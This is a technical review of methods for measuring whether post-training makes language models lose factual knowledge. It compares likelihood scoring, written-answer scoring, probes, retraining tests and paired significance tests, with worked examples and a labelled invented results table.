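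$$K_q(S)=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\right].$$

The same definition works for "external" scores, which use the model's token probabilities, and "internal" scores, which use its intermediate calculations. Three of the external scores were an answer's probability, its length-normalised probability, and the probability that the model would call the answer true when shown it. The internal score came from a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from the model's hidden state whether an answer is correct.

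One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the designation "B58" with a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The candidates included two correct answers and four wrong ones, making eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Answer probability ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, the true-or-false prompt in five, and the probe in all eight.

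The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, used another model to grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe's average $K$ was about 40% higher than the best external score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

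On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. The probe is unlikely to have just favoured typical answers. Its correct training examples were answers that the models gave under greedy decoding, so a probe that did so would tend to reject an answer that the model never wrote.

These results weaken the case for answer-text scoring as a way to uncover hidden knowledge. An answer that a model almost never writes also has a very low likelihood score. Picking the most probable of the sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 22.3%. Using the probe to pick, after adding any missing correct answers to the samples, gave 32.0%. The true-or-false prompt was the best external score in every test, which suggests that the models can use some of their hidden knowledge to recognize correct answers.

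The study didn't test the base versions, so it can't show whether tuning hid the knowledge. A probe also needs labelled examples, and the model may be unable to use the information the probe finds.

### Forgetting that further training can undo

Research on fine-tuning gives more direct evidence that a score can fall while the facts remain. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024) that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning skews this inference toward the tasks in the new training data. Palit, Draye and colleagues cite this work in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) as showing that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

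Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested this with invented people, so that the model could not have learned their birthdays and employers elsewhere. They trained a model on 100,000 biographies, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on data about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

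Briefly retraining the model on questions about half of the original material returned its accuracy on the other half to nearly 100%. Accuracy still reached 96% when the retraining came after all the training on new people. The retraining could not have taught the model the answers for the other half, so they must have survived in the weights.

Palit and colleagues found that facts can even return without any such retraining. They trained a model on two sets of biographies, then on new ones whose answers overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and later declined slowly. In a simplified model, they show that new training moves the internal states of all the old facts in roughly the same direction:

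$$\dot h\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta.$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which an old fact's internal state moves, $\alpha$ measures how much the facts' internal keys have in common, and $\bar\delta$ is the average error gradient on the new facts. This common shift favours the new answers but barely changes the old facts' positions relative to one another, so it is reversible. Small changes specific to each fact build up separately and cause the lasting loss, which can't be told apart from the reversible shift using a single accuracy figure.

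Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, found a similar pattern with real facts. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on medical multiple-choice questions. Its score on TriviaQA, a trivia test without answer options, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its score on the non-medical parts of MMLU rose from 64.8% to 65.5%. When they tested the same trivia facts in both formats, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8% on written answers but hardly changed on multiple choice.

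They then examined 300 questions that only the original model had answered correctly. For 77.3% of them, the fine-tuned model's response was too long or in the wrong format for the strict marking rule. With four solved examples added to the prompt, the fine-tuned model answered 90% of the 300 correctly. Most of the failures therefore came from how the model expressed its answers, though some answers were plainly wrong. The multiple-choice score may also have held up partly because the fine-tuning gave the model practice at multiple-choice questions.

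These experiments show that tuning can hide facts without erasing them. None of them used preference tuning, so they don't show how often RLHF or DPO does this.

### Counting the facts that change

Average accuracy can also hide losses if a model forgets some facts and gains others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compare the result on each question before and after training. Forgetting, $F$, is the share of questions that go from right to wrong. Backward transfer, $B$, is the share that go from wrong to right. If $a$ is accuracy, then

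$$F-B=a_{\text{pre}}-a_{\text{post}}.$$

A 10-point fall could mean that the model forgot 10% of the answers and gained none, or that it forgot 25% and gained 15%.

Some of these changes are just luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. There is then one lucky guess for every $k-1$ wrong ones, so lucky guesses make up $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of all answers. They multiply this share by the error rate after training and subtract the result:

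$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\qquad F_{\text{true}}=\max(F-F_{\text{chance}},\,0).$$

The correction for backward transfer has the same size. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answer becomes right. Then

$$F_{\text{true}}=0.10-\frac{0.20}{3}\times0.30=0.08,$$

or 8 points of forgetting. The paper's text gives about 6 points for a fall of this size, which doesn't match its formula.

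The correction is probably too small, because it treats a lucky guess as no more likely to turn wrong than any other answer. A model that scores 80% both before and after training, with no change in what it knows, must be guessing on about 26.7% of the questions. If it guesses afresh each time, $0.267\times0.25\times0.75$, or 5% of all answers, will go from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points, so it wrongly counts the other 3.7 as forgetting. Real models repeat many of their guesses, so the actual error is likely to be smaller.

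The researchers applied the method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 benchmarks with close to 100 subdomains. They scored each model on answers it gave in a fixed format after writing out its reasoning, and they also gave base models solved examples of the format. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, which was highest in culture and general knowledge, and improved maths scores. Reasoning training that started from base models caused similar forgetting but larger gains, especially in maths and logic. Larger models tended to forget less.

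Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that a measured loss may be a failure to elicit the answer, and that much of the gain probably reflects better elicitation. Some coding models put their answers inside Python code, and others gave a number when the question called for a letter. Such errors should affect most subjects, so they don't easily explain why losses peak in culture and general knowledge. Those peaks are the study's best sign of real forgetting, although a tuned model might also be more hesitant to answer questions about culture. Like other comparisons of base and released models, the study can't show that preference tuning caused the peaks.

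### Training that improves recall

In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) compared eight pairs of instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The reasoning models, which had more post-training, recalled more facts, which suggests that post-training doesn't uniformly reduce recall. One test asked what medical codes stand for. With a direct question, DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, scored 77.8% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1%. When the prompt told the models to work through the hierarchy of codes first, the gap shrank from 23.7 points to 7.5.

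The pattern also appeared on PopQA, which, unlike the medical questions, has no answer options. DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.0% and R1 51.3% when asked directly, and both scored 56.9% with a prompt that guided them through related facts. V3 could evidently recall more than its direct answers showed.

Released models differ in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on obscure facts that it had probably never seen. They tested it on common facts of different types, all of which it had got wrong in three attempts before training. Accuracy rose from 0% to 10.1%, compared with 0.96% after SFT on the same training facts. The training set did not contain the test facts, so the model must have become better at recalling facts it had already learned.

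Practice at retrieving facts seems to matter more than the use of reinforcement learning. Repeated supervised training on the model's own correct answers, with new samples at each step, reached 9.62%. The training rewarded correct answers, so rewarding responses that people like might not have the same effect. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that all post-training makes a model lose some of its knowledge.

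### What each pattern of scores supports

Neither likelihood nor generation is always the better measure. When only one score falls, the one that stays steady is usually better evidence of what remains in the weights, because a model can't keep answering correctly from information it has lost. However, if the model has become better at eliminating options or following the test's format, that improvement can hide a real loss.

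| Likelihood score | Written score | What this supports | Most useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Real loss is more likely, though both methods may have failed | Brief retraining, with a probe as a second check |
| Falls | Holds or rises | Tuning changed the ranking of letters or wordings, with little sign of lost knowledge | Solved examples for letter scoring, paraphrased options for answer-text scoring |
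| Holds or rises | Falls | The model recognises answers but has trouble producing or formatting them | Solved examples, then brief retraining if the gap remains |
| Holds or rises | Holds or rises | No large net loss on these questions | Question-by-question comparison, and the same facts without options |

Giving the model solved examples is the easiest of these tests to run. The evaluator should give them to both checkpoints and score each on the whole benchmark. Chen and colleagues' 90% recovery rate covers only questions that the fine-tuned model had failed, so it doesn't show whether the examples made other answers worse.

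Paraphrasing the options can reveal whether tuning only changed a model's preferred wording, but paraphrasing the question may reveal less. Calderon and colleagues found no significant differences in 104 statistical comparisons between two phrasings of their questions. Reversing the question or supplying the original context had a much larger effect.

A linear probe can detect information that neither score reveals. To compare two checkpoints fairly, the evaluator should train a separate probe on each, using the same questions. If the probes do equally well, the tuned model probably still has the information. If the tuned model's probe does worse, tuning may have removed the information or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

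Brief retraining is the strongest test when the facts are unrelated to one another, as in the invented biographies. Real facts are connected, and retraining can also teach a model how to take the test, so the base checkpoint needs to be retrained in the same way for comparison. For example, the base checkpoint might score 70% and the tuned one 60%. If retraining on half the questions brings them to 74% and 73% on the other half, most of the original gap came from the tuned model's difficulty retrieving facts it still had. If retraining brings them to 74% and 64%, the tuned model has probably lost some of the facts.

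## How should checkpoints be scored before and after tuning?

Probes and retraining help explain why a score fell, but the researcher first has to measure the fall properly. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Score the base, SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints on the same questions, by letter scoring and by written answers.
2. Run each tuned checkpoint with the base checkpoint's plain prompt, and again with its own chat template.
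3. Run every checkpoint without solved examples and with five that teach only the format.
4. Show each question with its options in several orders.
5. Choose the decoding method, length limit, stopping rule and extraction rule before looking at any scores, and keep them the same at every stage.
6. Save the result for each question as well as the average.

Comparing the SFT checkpoint with the preference-tuned checkpoint isolates the effect of preference tuning. Using both prompts in step 2 separates the effect of the new weights from the effect of the template.

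### Examples, option order and decoding

Examples that teach only the format should come from outside the test questions, and their correct answers should be spread evenly across the letters. Gu and colleagues chose their five examples per benchmark by hand, partly to avoid answer sets such as four A's and one B.

Including examples in the prompt can greatly change the measured effect of tuning. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 base and tuned models with up to ten examples. The table shows accuracy before and after post-training for two base-tuned pairs.

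| Model and benchmark | Scoring | No examples | Change | Five examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, HellaSwag | Letter | 25.2 → 86.3 | +61.1 | 81.6 → 93.6 | +12.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B, HellaSwag | Answer text | 81.0 → 80.7 | −0.3 | 82.5 → 81.7 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ARC-Easy | Letter | 67.4 → 75.3 | +7.9 | 46.0 → 74.1 | +28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ARC-Easy | Answer text | 55.0 → 62.0 | +7.0 | 68.8 → 66.6 | −2.2 |

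It's worth scoring checkpoints both with and without examples, because either setting can distort the gain from tuning. Without examples, the Mistral base checkpoint's letter score was at chance, so most of its 61-point gain came from learning the format. For the small Llama model, examples greatly lowered the base checkpoint's letter score, which exaggerated the gain. Lee and colleagues drew their examples at random, and an uneven mix of answer letters may partly explain the drop.

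*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,444 sentence pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect sentence. It used both statement ranking and letter scoring of a question that asked which sentence was correct. Across six pairs of base and tuned models, tuning lowered the statement-ranking score in five pairs but raised the letter score in four. Option order also matters in letter scoring.

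Babarytskyi and colleagues asked each question in both orders, and ten models chose the same letter both times on more than 95% of pairs. They conclude that these models' letter scores mostly measure a preference for one position. That would be true of scores from a single order, but they averaged the log-odds over both orders, which cancels a constant preference for either letter. For example, if a model favours the correct sentence by 0.5 and the letter A by 3, its log-odds for the correct sentence are 3.5 when that sentence is A and −2.5 when it is B. The model picks A both times, but the average is 0.5, which is its preference for the correct sentence.

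This probably explains how the base version of Gemma 3 12B scored 84.6% while choosing the same sentence in both orders only 19% of the time. Averaging over orders is therefore a good remedy, especially for a model this inconsistent. With four options, four rotations put each option under each letter once.

Greedy decoding is the simplest choice for written answers, but it can give a different accuracy than sampling. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

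Miller recommends scoring by the probability of the correct token when no reasoning is needed, because this removes sampling noise. This score is a poor choice for measuring the effect of tuning, since sharpening the model's output distribution would be enough to change it.

The researcher should report each accuracy figure with the average off-option mass, the shares of refusals and unparsed responses, and how often the letter and written answers agree. Someone should also read a sample of responses from each stage to check that the answers were extracted correctly.

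### Testing a difference on the same questions

Two checkpoints find many of the same questions easy or hard. A test that treats their scores as independent ignores this and overstates the uncertainty. McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the result changed. If $b$ questions went from right to wrong and $c$ went from wrong to right, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

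A $\chi^2$ value above 3.84 corresponds to $p<0.05$. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 66% to 64%. If 30 answers became wrong and 10 became right, $\chi^2=19^2/40\approx9.0$, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. If 120 became wrong and 100 became right, $\chi^2=19^2/220\approx1.6$, and the same 2-point fall could easily be noise. An unpaired test gives the same result in both cases, and because its margin of error is about 4.2 points, it would find neither fall significant.

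When few answers change, the exact version of the test is safer. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, explains that this version treats each changed answer as a coin toss. With five changes or fewer, the result can't reach $p<0.05$ even if every change goes in the same direction, because $2\times0.5^5\approx0.063$.

A confidence interval is more useful than a p-value for showing that a loss is small. For $n$ questions, the approximate 95% interval for the loss is

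$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

In the first case above, the loss is between 0.8 and 3.2 points.

The researcher may also want to know whether the two methods disagree about the effect of tuning. Let $g_i$ and $l_i$ be 1 if the written answer and the letter answer to question $i$ are right, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$d_i=\bigl(g_i^{\text{tuned}}-g_i^{\text{base}}\bigr)-\bigl(l_i^{\text{tuned}}-l_i^{\text{base}}\bigr)$$

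averages to $\Delta_{\text{gen}}-\Delta_{\text{letter}}$, and its standard error is the standard deviation of $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt n$.

If the model samples several answers per question, each question's score becomes a fraction, and the same kind of standard error applies to the differences. Averaging over more samples can make much smaller differences detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. A paired test reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

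These formulas assume that questions are independent. When several questions share a passage, the standard error has to account for the grouping. In Miller's calculations, doing so more than tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. Testing many benchmarks also produces false positives. The Holm correction reduces them by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library for such tests and reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in one public ranking were not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

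Significance tests don't protect against a faulty scoring method. If an extraction rule fails on one checkpoint's phrasing, McNemar's test can give a highly significant difference even if both checkpoints answer equally well.

### An invented example

The results below are invented. Three checkpoints answer the same 2,000 four-option questions, with five examples in every prompt. Refusals and unparsed responses count as wrong, and agreement covers only responses that give an option.

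| Checkpoint | Prompt | Letter accuracy | Off-option mass | Written accuracy | Refused | Unparsed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Plain | 66.0% | 3% | 61.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 93% |
| SFT | Plain | 66.5% | 4% | 65.5% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 94% |
| SFT | Template | 66.3% | 12% | 66.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 94% |
| DPO | Plain | 65.8% | 10% | 65.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 93% |
| DPO | Template | 60.5% | 85% | 64.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 84% |

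The usual comparison, between the base checkpoint's letter score and the DPO checkpoint's written score, gives a loss of 2 points. Using letter scores for both checkpoints gives a loss of 5.5 points with the template, while using written scores for both gives a gain of 3.

The gain in the generation-based score comes from SFT, and most of it is probably due to format. If a manual check found the correct answer in 90 of the base checkpoint's 140 unparsed responses and in 10 of the SFT checkpoint's 20, counting these as correct would shrink the gain from 5 points to 1.

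DPO lowered the letter score by 5.8 points with the template and by 0.7 without it. The larger drop is weak evidence of lost knowledge because, with the template, the DPO checkpoint puts 85% of its probability on tokens other than the option letters. If 64 letter answers became wrong and 50 became right without the template, the confidence interval for that change would run from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.3.

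DPO also lowered the written score by 2 points with the template. If 110 answers became wrong and 70 became right, $\chi^2\approx8.5$, so the fall is unlikely to be chance. But the DPO checkpoint refused 50 questions that the SFT checkpoint had answered, 38 of them correctly. On the 1,940 questions that neither refused, 72 answers became wrong and 70 became right, and the interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.1.

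The researcher can conclude that DPO made this model less useful on these questions, because the model refused more of them. There is no sign that it lost knowledge overall, although a loss of about a point is still possible. The 72 new errors might be forgotten facts or changed guesses. Rerunning the SFT checkpoint with reordered options would show how many answers change without any training, and a chance correction like Harmon and colleagues' gives a rougher estimate. Letter scoring in the plain prompt can check whether the DPO checkpoint still has the knowledge to answer the questions it refused.

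### OLMES

OLMES, a standard from Gu and colleagues, already specifies many of these choices for base checkpoints. For ten multiple-choice benchmarks, it fixes the questions, exact prompt, five examples and normalisation of answer-text scores. Without such a standard, the reported gap between two models can vary widely. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B were less than a point apart on Hugging Face's leaderboard but 11 points apart in Meta's figures, which used letter scoring.

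OLMES, the published standard, leaves tuned checkpoints, written answers, answer extraction and chat prompts to future work. Its rule of keeping the higher of the letter and answer-text scores can also mislead when measuring the effect of tuning, because the higher-scoring method can change between checkpoints. In Lee and colleagues' zero-shot HellaSwag results, the rule would select the answer-text score for the Mistral base checkpoint (81.0%) and the letter score for the tuned one (86.3%). The resulting 5.3-point gain differs from the gain measured by either method alone. A researcher can use OLMES prompts for the likelihood half of the comparison but should report both the letter and answer-text scores.

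### Choosing the format for each question

Lee and colleagues propose choosing between letter and answer-text scoring separately for each question. The better format varies by task. Without examples in the prompt, their 22 models averaged 63.6% by letter and 40.1% by answer text on MMLU, but 34.4% by letter and 70.8% by answer text on HellaSwag.

Researchers trained a small classifier to pick the format. When people labelled its training questions by grammatical rules, it mostly scored lower than using each benchmark's better format throughout, by 7.9 points on MMLU and 17.0 on OpenBookQA. When the labels came from the format in which the tested model did better, scores rose by 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 7.4 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but fell by 1.2 on MMLU.

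These gains may not be real. The paper lists the position of the correct answer among the classifier's inputs, although another passage mentions only the question's text. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.1% by letter on HellaSwag, as it would if it always picked the same letter. In that case, a classifier given the correct position could choose letter scoring whenever that letter was correct and answer-text scoring, which is 62.7% accurate, for the rest. It would then score about $0.25+0.75\times0.627$, or 72.0%, close to the reported 71.8%. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 8B gives 83.9%, close to the reported 83.6%. This doesn't prove that the answers leaked, but the gains need checking with a classifier that isn't given the correct positions.

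Even without a leak, the method is not well suited to comparing base and tuned checkpoints. It searches for the format in which each model does best, so the two could answer the same question in different formats.

### Marking free responses against a reference answer

Removing the answer options prevents a model from using them as clues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, give the model only the question, then ask a second model whether the response means the same as the reference answer. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to hard maths problems, using as the standard a program that checks mathematical equality. The table gives agreement as Scott's $\pi$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

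| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model under test judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Answer-text scoring | 0.07 |

About 85% of the multiple-choice errors were questions that the model got right with options but wrong without them. The 0.07 is weaker evidence against likelihood scoring than it looks, because the standard here is whether the model solves the problem in writing, and answer-text scoring doesn't let the model work through the problem first. The result is therefore little evidence about how well likelihood scoring works for simple facts.

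Chandak and colleagues also had people grade responses to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, and recent matching models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Without the options, several models changed rank, and scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points. Matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options.

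The main drawback is that many questions don't work without their options. Keeping only questions that were specific and had a single answer removed more than half of the set and tilted the rest towards science and maths. The researchers didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well.

*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wordy, hedged or self-contradictory responses could fool answer matchers. These responses generally didn't raise scores and often lowered them, which is reassuring when the tuned checkpoint writes longer responses. Right-or-wrong marking was harder to fool than partial credit. The choice of matcher still matters, since Gemma-2-2B gave far higher scores than the other matchers on GPQA Diamond, sometimes marking every response correct.

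Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, also favour having models construct and explain answers, but they would keep multiple choice and repair it, for example with scoring that discourages guessing. For a tuning comparison, using both formats is sensible because tuning can affect recall and recognition differently.

### Which method suits which purpose?

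| Purpose | Most useful score |
|---|---|
| Tracking pretraining | Answer-text scoring at first, with letter scoring once it rises above chance |
| Using the model to rank texts | The likelihood score that the application will use, with the same normalisation |
| Predicting what users see | Written answers with the chat template and the product's decoding settings, without options where possible |
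| Estimating an alignment tax | Both methods at every stage, with paired tests |

If the estimate of an alignment tax includes answer-text scores, paraphrased options, as in ParaEval, are a useful check.

If a hosted model doesn't expose the probabilities needed for likelihood scoring, an evaluator can sample many answers to each question and count how often each option appears. With 100 samples, the standard error of each option's share is at most 5 percentage points. These shares estimate the probability of each written answer, not of the first token, so this is still generation scoring. If the company also withholds the base checkpoint, outsiders can't measure the effect of tuning by either method.
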